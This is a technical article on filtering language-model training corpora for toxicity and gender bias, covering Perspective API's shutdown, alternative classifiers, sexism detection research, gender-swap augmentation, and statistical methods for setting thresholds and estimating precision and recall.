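Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026. According to its notice, Jigsaw stopped handling new access requests in February and will not directly help users move to another tool. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 29 used it to filter pretraining text and 61 used it to evaluate language models.

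The Perspective API was popular because it was free, answered in about a tenth of a second, covered 18 languages and had better documentation than most commercial services. But it was never built to score whole corpora. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day from all its users, so scoring Dolma's four billion documents would have taken up that entire capacity for eight days, even at one request per document.

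Hartmann and colleagues criticize Jigsaw mainly for retraining the classifier without giving users a version number or a full record of changes. In 2019, Borkan and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, could still compare two numbered versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. After the updates, a filter with the same threshold would have removed about half as many of these texts.

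They also object that one company's definition became the standard for a whole field. The definition assumes that toxic comments drive people away, but some research has found that toxic posts keep people on a site. It fits a novel or a court report even less well, because there is no discussion to leave. Coverage also varied by language. One abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi, while the same insult scored 0.97 in English.

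Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a builder who submitted whole pages got a score for roughly the first 80 words. Its documentation did not mention this limit. Mendu and colleagues used pieces of 500 characters, which just fit. Jigsaw calibrated Perspective's scores on a dataset that was half toxic. If a score of 0.8 is accurate on that dataset, the odds are 4 to 1 that the text is toxic. In a corpus where only 4% of texts are toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 1 to 6, or a probability of about 14%.

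The most damaging mistake is to use the same classifier to filter the training text and to grade the trained model, because the grade then hides the classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives high toxicity scores to harmless text in a certain dialect. The filter deletes that text, so the model rarely writes in the dialect, and the classifier scores the model as less toxic. Hate speech that the classifier cannot detect stays in the corpus, and if the model repeats it, the classifier misses it again.

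Despite these criticisms, Perspective was not necessarily worse than its rivals. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw published much more about its tool than its commercial competitors did, which made its faults easier to find. They also cite a comparison on real-world posts in which Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still outperformed academic models.

### Replacing it

No available classifier meets all of Hartmann and colleagues' requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data with Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and it covers only seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but it has thirteen fixed categories, and the company can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest". Llama Guard and Google's similar ShieldGemma let users write their own definition of harm, which they then have to document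 as carefully as the model. Hartmann and colleagues recommend models that anyone can download and that have clear version numbers.

For English comments and reviews, Detoxify or a model trained on the same data that needs less compute is a reasonable start. For web pages or books, a builder should first label a few hundred documents from the corpus and test several classifiers on them. If none is good enough, a large language model can label a bigger sample, which is then used to train a small encoder. HarmFormer was trained this way, as was Celadon, a classifier for historical text by Arnett and colleagues. People should check some of the large model's labels, and the final test should use only labels that people made or corrected. If the text to be filtered is a benchmark of a few thousand items, a large model can judge every item.

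Builders who relied on Perspective can still compare a new tool with it. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between May and August 2026. Running a new classifier on the same texts shows where the two tools differ, but not which is right. The researchers recommend using human labels, where possible, to evaluate the trained model.

### Freezing the version

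Open tools also change, so the name "Detoxify" alone is not enough to identify a filter. Unitary's *Detoxify* (2024) records that in October 2021 Unitary replaced the multilingual model with one trained on more data, and the AUC rose from 0.897 to 0.921. In the original model, Unitary renamed the label "identity_hate" to "identity_attack". Unitary also warns that the copies on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, give different results from its own library.

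Filtering a large corpus can take weeks, and changing the classifier partway through causes problems even if the new version is better. Later documents are judged by a different standard from earlier ones, the threshold no longer has the precision and recall that the builder measured, and nobody can reproduce or explain a particular deletion afterwards.

The remedy is to save a copy of the exact model before choosing the threshold, and to use only that copy until the whole corpus is finished. The builder should also record the software version, how documents were split or shortened, the label used, the threshold and, for a large language model, the full instructions. A builder can't save a copy of a model offered only through an online service that can change without notice, which is a good reason to avoid such services for filtering. When a new version appears, the builder can test it on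 the same hand-labelled documents and, if it is worth adopting, choose a new threshold and score the original, unfiltered corpus again.

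## Filtering for gender bias

Jigsaw's comments have no labels for gender bias, so a classifier trained on them finds prejudice only where it comes with rudeness, and the two often occur separately. Moon and colleagues' labelling guide for their Korean comments gives "Wife must be obedient to her husband's words" as an example of gender bias, although the sentence contains no insult. Of the Korean comments, 26.6% were hateful or offensive without showing any social bias.

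Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, found the same split in English. They collected 2,000 comments whose toxicity score from Perspective differed by at least 0.8 from the score of their own sexism classifier. Half came from Reddit and half from Gab, a social network with many far-right users. One of the two classifiers was surely wrong about some of them, but a filter using only the toxicity score would have treated these comments very differently from one using the sexism score.

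### What sexism detectors learn to find

Kirk and colleagues built EDOS, a dataset of 20,000 comments from those two sites. Three of nineteen trained annotators, all women, labelled each comment, and experts settled disagreements. EDOS defines sexism as abuse of women, open or implied, because of their gender. That is narrower than the Korean definition of gender bias, which also covers prejudice about sexual orientation. About 24% of the comments are sexist, because the researchers searched for likely cases.

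The dataset divides sexist comments into four categories and eleven subcategories. Most polite sexism falls under "animosity", which includes backhanded compliments such as "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished".

In a public competition, 84 teams built detectors for sexist comments. The organisers ranked them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. The best team scored 0.875, while labelling every comment "not sexist" would have scored 0.43. The best scores were lower for choosing among the four categories (0.733) and the eleven subcategories (0.561).

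All ten of the best detectors missed the same 100 or so of the 970 sexist comments in the test set:

| Category | What it covers | Sexist comments in the test | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Threatening or encouraging harm to women | 89 | about 9 (10%) |
| Derogation | Open insults and demeaning descriptions | 454 | about 34 (7%) |
| Animosity | Stereotypes, sexist jokes, backhanded compliments, casual slurs | 333 | about 41 (12%) |
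| Prejudiced discussion | Denying discrimination or justifying mistreatment | 94 | about 16 (17%) |

The detectors did best on open insults and worst on arguments that justify unequal treatment, which can be civil. Kirk and colleagues read 100 of the shared errors and attributed 24 to incorrect labels. Among the rest, the detectors often missed sexism expressed through compliments, jokes and irony. They also wrongly flagged comments that objected to sexism, neutral descriptions of anti-feminist groups, and criticism of one particular woman.

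Detectors have improved since then. *Explaining Matters* (Khan, Jhumka and Pergola, 2025) reports a score of 0.877 on the basic question from using definitions of sexism to generate extra training examples, and 0.882 from a second method. *When in Doubt, Consult* (Alajmi and Pergola, 2025) reports 0.921 from a two-stage system. A small language model trained on sexism datasets classifies each comment and passes those it classifies with low confidence to a larger model. The larger model generates a debate about the comment between several roles, including a linguist, a lawyer and a victim of sexism. Another model then makes the final classification based on the debate.

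The small model alone scored 0.899, so most of the accuracy came from that stage. GPT-5.2, given only a simple instruction and no task-specific training, scored 0.731. Newer models may do better, but a strong general model will not necessarily outperform a small one trained for the task.

The wording of the instruction also affects how well a model detects sexism. In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of instruction on eight OpenAI models, using social media posts in English and Spanish. A one-line request to classify a post as sexist or not gave an average F1 of 0.66, while a checklist of five criteria gave 0.73. Training GPT-4o on labelled posts raised its F1 from 0.72 to as much as 0.83.

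Wang and colleagues also let the trained model skip half the posts and classify only those it was most likely to get right. Its accuracy on the remaining half was 96.2% when it was given the annotators' level of agreement on each post. When the system had to predict that agreement from the text, accuracy was 88.7%, barely above the 87.9% it achieved using the model's own confidence. Text in a new corpus has no annotations, so a filter builder should expect accuracy close to the two lower figures.

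### Stereotypes in articles and speeches

These detectors were all trained on social media, but much polite bias occurs in other kinds of writing. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) presents a stereotype detector built for a corpus of web pages, news and Wikipedia. The detector first picks out sentences that contain a word for a group, such as "woman" or "father". One language model flags possible stereotypes among them, and a larger one records features of the wording, such as how far the sentence generalises. A formula turns these features into a score for the stereotype's strength, and the system deletes sentences that score above a threshold.

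On StereoSet, a collection of short sentences written to test for stereotypes, this detector had a macro-F1 of 0.91. On 134 sentences from the real corpus it had 0.72, even at the threshold that worked best for them. The macro-F1 of Perspective's identity attack score also fell, from 0.77 to 0.64, and that of a classifier trained partly on StereoSet fell from 0.91 to 0.56. Görge and colleagues chose the real sentences partly by how much different detectors agreed on them, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole corpus. But a high score on invented sentences is poor evidence that a detector will work on articles.

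People also find bias hard to identify in formal language. For *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026), two annotators labelled parliamentary speeches. Their agreement on whether a speech was sexist had a kappa of only 0.34 (kappa is read the same way as alpha). For benevolent sexism, which is expressed as praise or protection, it was 0.27. The Korean labellers' alpha for gender bias was 0.77, but they judged blunter text under different instructions. If careful readers disagree as often as they did on the parliamentary speeches, a builder cannot measure a detector's precision on formal text with much confidence.

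*Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025) describes a bias detector for library and archive catalogue descriptions, with two labels, "Stereotype" and "Omission". A filter that only deletes text cannot correct an omission, because removing an incomplete description does not supply the missing information.

### Gendered text and prejudiced text

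Some tools described as gender bias classifiers measure something other than bias. For example, the classifier in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) predicts the gender of the person a text is about, the person it addresses, and the person who wrote or said it. Its training data included Wikipedia biographies, Yelp reviews and film subtitles.

For the test, crowdworkers rewrote lines of conversation so that the gender was clear, as in "I went for a coffee with my friend and her dog". The classifier was right 63% of the time about the person discussed, 78% about the person addressed and 72% about the speaker. (These average 71%, although the paper's own table gives 67%.)

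Dinan and colleagues use "bias" to mean any statistical difference between texts associated with men and with women. "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" is strongly gendered in this sense but not prejudiced. In a set of 65,000 Wikipedia biographies, the classifier gave an average masculinity score of 0.90 to biographies of men and 0.04 to biographies of women. A developer who tried to remove prejudice by deleting the pages it scored as most feminine would mainly delete biographies of women.

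One of the pages the classifier rated most feminine was about the actress Linda Darnell, and its most gendered paragraph mentions that she paused her career because of her husband. Dinan and colleagues see this as a stereotype about women's careers. It may also be a fact about her life, and deleting it would make the biography less accurate. This kind of classifier is better suited to measuring who a corpus is about than to choosing what to remove.

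### The word "she" as a shortcut

A detector trained on real examples of prejudice can still end up detecting mentions of gender. In tests by Moon and colleagues, a network that looks for telling strings of characters flagged the compliment "I think she is the prettiest among all the celebs" but missed "What a long life for a GAY".

Moon and colleagues explain that the bias labels in their data correlate strongly with common gender words such as "she" and "man". A model can therefore classify many comments correctly just by giving those words a high weight. "Gay" was probably too rare in the data to get a high weight. This shortcut works tolerably on comments about celebrities, where remarks about women are often biased, but in an encyclopedia or a newspaper "she" usually just refers to a woman.

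BERT did better because it uses more context, but KLUE's gender bias detector was trained on the same comments and may still rely partly on the shortcut.

Removing gendered words from the training data would not fully solve the problem. Dinan and colleagues trained a version of their classifier on Wikipedia text without gendered words or names, and it still correctly labeled 82% of the texts about men and 83% of those about women. Other words also indicate gender, such as "romantically" and "pregnant", which are unusually common in women's biographies.

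A builder can easily check for the shortcut by swapping the gender in a few hundred harmless sentences and scoring both versions of each. If "She is a talented actress" scores much higher than "He is a talented actor", the mention of a woman is raising the score.

### Imbalance across the corpus

A corpus can also be biased even if none of its sentences are. Dinan and colleagues found that "presiding", "oversee" and "finance" were unusually common in Wikipedia biographies of men, and "cooking", "danced" and "kissing" in those of women. Each sentence may be accurate and respectful, but a model trained on them learns to associate certain activities with each gender.

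The simplest imbalance is in how often men and women appear at all. Görge and colleagues counted 592,243 male words and 235,461 female words in their corpus, so 71.6% of the gendered words were male. They summarise this with a score that adds up each group's distance from an equal share and halves the total:

imbalance = ½ × (|0.716 − 0.5| + |0.284 − 0.5|) = 0.216

With two groups, the score is 0 for perfect balance and 0.5 if only one group appears.

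Deleting biased sentences hardly affects this imbalance. Görge and colleagues' detector marked 13,452 sentences for removal, 2.6% of those with a gendered word. To equalise the male and female word counts by deletion alone, they would have had to remove about 60% of the male words.

Deletion can even increase the imbalance, since women's share falls whenever the deleted text mentions women more than the remaining text does. Dinan and colleagues ran their classifier on comments labelled safe or offensive. Of the comments it judged to be about a man or a woman, 29% of the offensive ones were about women, compared with 19% of the safe ones. The classifier often misjudges which gender a comment is about, so these shares are rough, but removing the offensive comments would apparently have left a collection even more about men. Some toxicity filters do disproportionately remove sentences that mention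 women. Counting male and female words before and after filtering takes little effort and shows whether women's share has fallen.

### Swapping gendered words

The usual remedy for imbalance is counterfactual data augmentation. A program finds sentences with gendered words and swaps those words, so that "He is a software developer" becomes "She is a software developer". It then either adds the new sentence to the corpus, which makes the corpus larger, or replaces the original, which is lost.

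Swapping gendered words by word list produces many errors. For example, a biography of Napoleon with female pronouns is false. Görge and colleagues replaced about 190,000 sentences this way and reduced the imbalance from 0.216 to 0.121, but one person checked 100 results and found only 40% correct.

They then tried a more careful method. It skips sentences that contain years or political or historical terms, and swaps only as many sentences as it needs for balance. A language model chooses most of the replacement words and checks the finished sentence. This method changed about 80,000 sentences and reduced the imbalance further, to 0.080. However, 23% of the checked results were wrong, which is a high error rate for deliberate changes to a corpus.

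Görge and colleagues trained three existing language models further on the altered text, but it was unclear whether the alterations reduced the models' bias. The models became less biased on several tests, but models trained further on unaltered text from the same corpus often improved as much or more. Many earlier experiments lacked this comparison, so the improvements attributed to swapping may have come from the extra training.

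### Retraining a small model on each version of the corpus

The cleanest test of a filter is to train two models from scratch, one on the original corpus and one on the filtered corpus. This takes too much computation to repeat often with a large model, so Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, used a small one. BabyLMs are trained on only 100 million words, about as many as a child has heard by the age of 13. The words come from speech to children, children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and similar sources. Their BabyLM took about 30 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

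The team first checked that the small BabyLM was a fair substitute for BERT by applying several known methods of reducing bias to both. The two models' scores changed in very similar ways (a correlation of 0.98).

Male terms made up 2.07% of the corpus and female terms 1.03%. Detoxify and a hate speech classifier together flagged 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. This is surprisingly high for a corpus meant to resemble a child's experience, but the team read 200 of the flagged sentences and agreed with the vast majority of the flags.

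They measured bias by averaging scores from StereoSet and a similar test, CrowS-Pairs. Both tests compare the probability a model assigns to a stereotypical sentence or phrase with the probability it assigns to an alternative that contradicts or avoids the stereotype. A score of 50 means the model has no overall preference. They measured performance by averaging scores from three tests of grammar, dialogue and basic knowledge of the world. Each model trained for the same number of steps, regardless of the size of its corpus.

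| Change to the corpus | Bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the toxic and hateful sentences | Fell markedly | Fell slightly |
| Control: delete as many clean sentences | No comparable fall | Fell by about the same amount |
| Have a language model rewrite the toxic sentences | Fell a little | Rose slightly |
| Add a gender-swapped copy of every gendered sentence | Clearly lower | Slower to improve, then close to the original |
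| Control: duplicate as many random sentences | Fell a little | Fell by about the same amount as with swapping |
| Swap gender or race at random throughout | Fell more than with swapped copies | Rose slightly |

Trhlik and colleagues compared nine BabyLMs and found that those that performed better were also more biased (a correlation of 0.83), presumably because a model has to learn language well before it can learn stereotypes. Any change that makes a model learn less could therefore lower its bias score. The controls for this are the best part of the design. Deleting clean sentences hurt performance as much as deleting toxic ones but reduced bias much less, so the content of the toxic sentences must have mattered.

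Rewriting had less effect than one might expect. The team instructed Llama 3.3, a large open model, to make the toxic sentences harmless without changing their meaning, and discarded only the 0.42% of sentences that it could not clean up. The team suspects that the rewritten text introduced Llama's own biases. The instruction to preserve meaning may also have contributed, because a faithful rewrite of an insulting sentence that claims women cannot do mathematics would make the same claim politely.

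Adding swapped copies made the corpus about 59% larger. The model trained on it learned more slowly at first, but its bias did not keep growing, unlike that of the model trained on the original corpus. Repeating the experiment with four different random starting points gave similar results.

The last method in the table, perturbation augmentation, uses a language model trained to rewrite passages with a different gender or race. It changed 85% of the passages, nearly all by gender, and about a third of the gender changes were to non-binary. Trhlik and colleagues think it worked better than simple swapping because it varied the wording more and also covered race.

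The team shows the effects as curves over the course of training and gives no final scores in the text, so terms such as "markedly" are hard to turn into numbers. They report repeated runs only for the swapped copies. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also cover race, religion and other traits, and the team averaged across all of them, so some or even most of the drop after deletion may be unrelated to gender. Scores on tests like these are also only weakly related to how a model treats people in actual use.

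The BabyLM is a small BERT-type model built to fill in missing words in English text. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using such models to find promising methods, which researchers should then confirm on larger ones, but they say a BabyLM cannot substitute for the models behind chatbots. Their deletion experiment also used toxicity and hate speech classifiers, which could easily have left a sentence like "Wife must be obedient to her husband's words" in the corpus, so it does not show what deleting polite sexism would achieve.

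## Setting the threshold

A classifier gives each text a score, and the builder deletes texts that score above a threshold. Some builders use a default threshold, some read examples until a value looks right, and some choose a value based on how much text they are willing to lose. The best-founded method weighs the harm of deleting acceptable text against the harm of keeping harmful text. It requires knowing how likely a text with a given score is to be harmful in the particular corpus, which the score alone does not reliably show.

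### Defaults, reading by hand and best F1

The common default threshold is 0.5. If scores are calibrated, deleting texts above 0.5 and keeping the rest gives the fewest total errors, because the deleted texts are more likely to be harmful than acceptable. But scores are rarely calibrated for a new corpus, and few builders consider missing a harmful text and deleting an acceptable one equally bad.

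Researchers also sometimes reuse a threshold from one classifier with another. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which runs several toxicity classifiers on online comments, gives the usual threshold as 0.5 for one classifier trained on Jigsaw's data and 0.6 for two versions of Detoxify. The 0.6 comes from earlier research that used it with Perspective, a different classifier whose scores may not match Detoxify's.

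KLUE set its thresholds by hand. Someone who reads twenty texts at each of several scores will notice an obvious failure, such as court reports among the top-scoring texts. But people who inspect a filter tend to read only what it flagged, so they learn about its precision but not about the harmful text it missed.

With labelled texts, a builder can calculate F1 at every possible threshold and choose the highest. This takes both kinds of error into account, but it trades one against the other in a way the builder may not want. Another way to write F1 is

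F1 = 2 × harmful texts removed ÷ (all texts removed + all harmful texts)

Removing another text with probability p of being harmful adds 2p, on average, to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. F1 therefore rises only if p is more than half its current value. On calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, so a worse classifier gets a lower threshold for removing text. The threshold is 0.45 for a classifier whose best F1 is 0.9, and 0.25 for one whose best is 0.5.

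The best F1 also depends on the test texts. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, built filters to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On artificial test documents, a large model given written instructions had the highest F1, 0.96. When they added it as a second check to a smaller classifier, the filter did worse on real training text. They chose their final threshold, 0.939, by comparing models trained on differently filtered text.

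### Removing a fixed share

One way to set a threshold is to remove a fixed share of the text, as the *Apertus* team did by removing the 5% with the highest toxicity scores in each language. The team trained its classifiers on data that was half toxic, counting a text as toxic if it scored even one point on any of five scales of harm. The classifiers' scores therefore can't be read as the probability that a web text is toxic, but removing a fixed share only requires ranking the texts.

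Flagging a fixed share of tokens is also useful for comparing classifiers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) sets each classifier's threshold so that it flags exactly 20% of tokens. Any difference between the trained models then comes from which tokens the classifiers flagged, not how many.

Deleting a fixed share of a corpus has a serious weakness, because the share limits the filter's precision and recall. If 2% of the corpus is harmful and the filter removes 5%, precision cannot exceed 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, even with a perfect classifier. If 10% is harmful, recall cannot exceed 5 ÷ 10, or 50%. Using 5% for every language ignores the possibility that one language's web pages contain much more abuse than another's.

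The *Apertus* team did not apply the rule to code, mathematics or two collections of educational web pages, which they considered selective enough already. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next version of the model keeps the same filters. More than 60% of the text-only data in its first two training stages comes from one of those educational collections or from code and mathematics. If the exemptions still apply, the toxicity filter covers less than 40% of that text.

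A better-informed way to set the threshold is to remove the same share of text as is actually harmful. *"You" Is Not Toxic* uses this as an alternative to the usual thresholds, setting each classifier to flag the same share of comments as people had labelled toxic. The number of flagged texts then equals the number of harmful ones, so there are as many false positives as false negatives, and precision equals recall. The builder first has to measure the harmful share by labelling a random sample of the text.

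### Weighing the two errors

Suppose a text has a probability p of being harmful. Deleting it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and each such mistake has a cost c_FP, the cost of a false positive. Keeping it is a mistake with probability p, at a cost c_FN, the cost of a false negative. On average, deleting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Rearranging gives the rule for deletion:

p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

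The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on how bad a wrong deletion is relative to a miss. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong deletion is nine times as bad, it is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9. If the scores are calibrated, KLUE's thresholds of 0.5 for gender bias and 0.9 for hate speech would suit a builder who considers the two errors equally bad when filtering gender bias, but a wrong deletion nine times as bad as a miss when filtering hate speech.

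Nobody knows these costs in money, but a builder can decide how many acceptable texts they would give up to remove one harmful text. If that number is k, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + k). A builder willing to give up four acceptable texts would delete any text with more than a 20% chance of being harmful.

The rule works only with probabilities. If the scores are not calibrated, the builder can label some texts in each score range and use the share that are harmful. In the invented set of 1,000 sentences from the start, that share was 60% for scores of 0.8 or more, 24% for scores from 0.5 to just under 0.8, and 1.1% below that. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the builder should delete only the top group, which leaves 34 errors instead of the 60 from a threshold of 0.5. A builder willing to lose four harmless sentences to remove one harmful one should also delete the middle group, because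 its 24% share is above the 20% cutoff that this trade implies.

The 24% matters here rather than the filter's overall precision of 37.5%. Good precision among the highest scores can raise the overall figure even when most deletions near the threshold are wrong.

How much a classifier's errors matter depends on what happens to the flagged text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a corpus whose builders kept harmful documents and added written reflections to them. A false positive meant only an unnecessary reflection, while a false negative left a harmful document without one, so they chose a low threshold that flagged 4.7% of documents. When they had some flagged documents scored again, 85% of those at the threshold score of 3 received a lower score. That many mistakes may be acceptable in a filter used to add reflections, but not in one used to delete documents.

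Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used two thresholds on one classifier in *DETER*. With medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they removed medical documents from a web corpus, then trained a model to get worse at predicting some of them.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Best F1 | about 0.72 | 0.85 |
| For removal: top-scoring documents, up to 20% of tokens | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| For training against: top-scoring documents, up to 5% of tokens | 0.94 | 0.51 |

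(The precision in the first row follows from the reported F1 of 0.78 and the 15% of medical documents that would have remained.) The threshold with the best F1 suited neither purpose. For removal, they wanted few misses, because a model can learn a subject from a few leftover documents. For the second use, they wanted few false positives, because training against a document about something else would damage knowledge they wanted to keep.

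A builder can also have a second model check the doubtful cases. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing the data used after pretraining, takes the highest of Detoxify's six scores for each example. Its sample configuration accepts examples below 0.1, rejects those above 0.5 and sends the rest to a large language model. For clinical, legal or social science text, *CuratorKIT* suggests raising the lower threshold to 0.2, which saves money by sending fewer examples to the language model. However, the toolkit would still reject a harmless court report that scored 0.7 without this second check.

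### When harmful text is rare

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Take a classifier with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05, so that it wrongly flags one acceptable text in twenty. If b is the base rate, then

precision = 0.8 × b ÷ (0.8 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b))

Here is the same classifier on two corpora of 100,000 texts:

| | 25% harmful | 0.5% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 25,000 | 500 |
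| Harmful texts removed | 20,000 | 400 |
| Acceptable texts removed | 3,750 | 4,975 |
| Precision | 84% | 7% |

The first column resembles the Korean comments used to train KLUE's detectors. The 0.5% in the second column is a round number assumed for ordinary text. It may be too high, since people who read KLUE's news headlines reported only 0.28% of them as toxic. The false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.4% for half of the deletions to be correct at a base rate of 0.5% and the same recall.

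The base rate also changes what a score means, and not only for Perspective. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on text that is 25% harmful, and gives a sentence 0.9. To find the probability in a corpus that is 0.5% harmful, it helps to work in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

new odds = odds from the score × (base-rate odds in the new corpus ÷ base-rate odds in the old one)

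A score of 0.9 gives odds of 9 to 1. The base-rate odds are 1 to 3 in the old text and 1 to 199 in the new corpus, so the new odds are 9 × (1/199) ÷ (1/3), or 27 to 199, a probability of about 12%. A builder who set the threshold at 0.9 because a wrong deletion seemed nine times as bad as a miss would delete sentences that are probably fine. In the new corpus, an even chance of harm requires a score of about 0.985, and a 90% chance requires about 0.998.

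Few classifiers are accurate enough at that end of the scale for the difference between 0.985 and 0.998 to be reliable. The correction also holds only if harmful text looks the same in both places and so does clean text, so that only their proportions differ. But clean news describes far more killings and trials than clean comments about celebrities do. If the classifier gives such reports high scores, the true probability is below 12%, and the builder can find it only by labelling news.

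### Sentences or whole documents

The right threshold also depends on whether the filter removes single sentences or whole documents. If a classifier flags 1% of clean sentences and one flag removes a document, the filter deletes about 39% of clean 50-sentence documents (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Deleting only the flagged sentences would remove 1% of the clean text.

Requiring more than one flag to remove a document greatly reduces the number of clean documents lost. With the same error rate, the filter would remove about 9% of clean 50-sentence documents if it required two flags, and 1.4% if it required three. These figures all assume that the classifier's mistakes are independent. The drawback is that a document with a single hateful sentence would stay in the corpus.

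*From Data to Device* (2026) describes a filter for a small German model that removes documents according to their ratio of profane words, with a threshold of 0.005, or one word in 200. The ratio is meant to avoid deleting documents over an isolated word. But a single profane word in a 100-word text is twice the threshold, so the rule protects long documents much better than short ones.

Averaging scores across a document has a different weakness, because the average could easily miss one vicious paragraph in a long, polite article. According to Soldaini and colleagues, Meta scored each line of the training documents for its open model Llama 2 for hate and averaged the results, but it did this to describe the data, not to filter it.

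Document length may matter even when a classifier gives each document a single score. In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, the toxicity filter removed 0.6% of the Hindi corpus's documents but 1.7% of its tokens. The flagged documents averaged about 3,100 tokens and the others about 1,100. In a Portuguese corpus with the same cutoff, described in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), the averages were much closer, at roughly 1,030 and 850. Toxic Hindi pages may be longer, or long pages may be flagged more often because they contain more text that could trigger the classifier. In either case, reporting only the number of documents removed can understate how much text is gone.

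### Estimating precision and recall from a sample

A random sample is a poor way to check a filter when harmful text is rare. Among 1,000 random sentences from a corpus that is 0.5% harmful, only about five would be harmful. Sampling by score uses the labellers' time better:

1. Score the whole corpus, or a very large random part of it, with the exact classifier and unit that the filter will use. Treat news, reviews and other genres separately.
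2. Divide the scores into bands, including at least one well below any threshold under consideration, and count the texts in each.
3. Draw texts at random from every band and mix them, so that labellers cannot guess the scores.
4. Have at least two people label each text, and settle their disagreements.
5. Multiply the harmful share in each band by the number of texts in that band, then add up the results above the threshold and over the whole corpus.

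The following invented figures are for a corpus of a million sentences.

| Score | Sentences in corpus | Labelled | Harmful among labelled | Estimated harmful in corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 4,000 | 200 | 120 | 2,400 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.9 | 16,000 | 200 | 30 | 2,400 |
| 0.1 to just under 0.5 | 80,000 | 200 | 4 | 1,600 |
| under 0.1 | 900,000 | 400 | 1 | 2,250 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 155 | 8,650 |

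A threshold of 0.5 would remove 20,000 sentences, of which about 4,800 are harmful, so its precision is 24%. There are 8,650 harmful sentences in total, so its recall is 55%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases precision to 60% but lowers recall to 28%.

Recall in step five can't be calculated from raw counts of the labelled sentences, because the labellers read one in 20 sentences from the top band and one in 2,250 from the bottom. Of the 155 sentences labelled harmful, 150 scored above 0.5, so it is easy to make this mistake and report a meaningless recall of 97%.

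Recall is also much less certain than precision. Finding one harmful sentence among 400 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.006% to 1.4% for the true share, or roughly 60 to 12,500 harmful sentences in the bottom band. Even if the estimates for the other bands were exact, recall at a threshold of 0.5 could be anywhere from 25% to 74%. Labelling several thousand low-scoring sentences would narrow the range. Splitting the bottom band with a second classifier or a list of slurs, then labelling more of the part that looks suspicious, would require less labelling, but the estimate still has to weight each part by its size.

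Many audits include no low-scoring documents. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* audited only flagged documents, and notes that it therefore could not measure how much harmful text the classifier had missed.

### How far people disagree

These calculations all assume that a text is either harmful or not. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and all five gave the same rating to only 15% of them.

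The researchers sampled comments across the whole range of Perspective scores, taking more from the ranges where a pilot study had found the most disagreement. They counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". By that standard, 19% of comments scoring 0.5 to 0.6 were toxic, 37% of those scoring 0.8 to 0.9, and 51% of those scoring above 0.9. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore have removed about as many acceptable comments as toxic ones.

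Many of the largest errors involved friendly swearing. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, although none of its raters found it toxic. Kumar and colleagues read 100 comments that Perspective had scored far too low and found that 39% were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. Raising the threshold to keep the friendly swearing would let through more of these attacks.

The researchers also looked for the threshold that gave the highest F1 for each person, based on which comments that person did not want to see. The median was 0.61, but for 21.6% of people the best threshold was 0, which flags every comment. When everyone's ratings were pooled, the highest F1 came at thresholds between 0.18 and 0.49, where Perspective's classification matched what the rater wanted only 37% of the time. F1 does not count comments that a filter correctly leaves alone, so the threshold with the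 highest F1 can be one that most people would find far too strict.

Personal thresholds raised the average accuracy to 68%. That figure is probably too high, since the researchers appear to have chosen and tested each threshold on the same 20 comments. Separate thresholds for broad groups helped much less. Of these groupings, age gave the largest gain, about 21% over the common threshold.

A social network could let each user choose a threshold, but a corpus builder sets one threshold for everyone who will use the model. The choice of labellers affects that threshold. With other traits held equal, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of abuse as for those who had not. They were 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for those to whom it was not.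 People who had seen others abused online were less likely to call a comment toxic, perhaps because they had become used to such comments.

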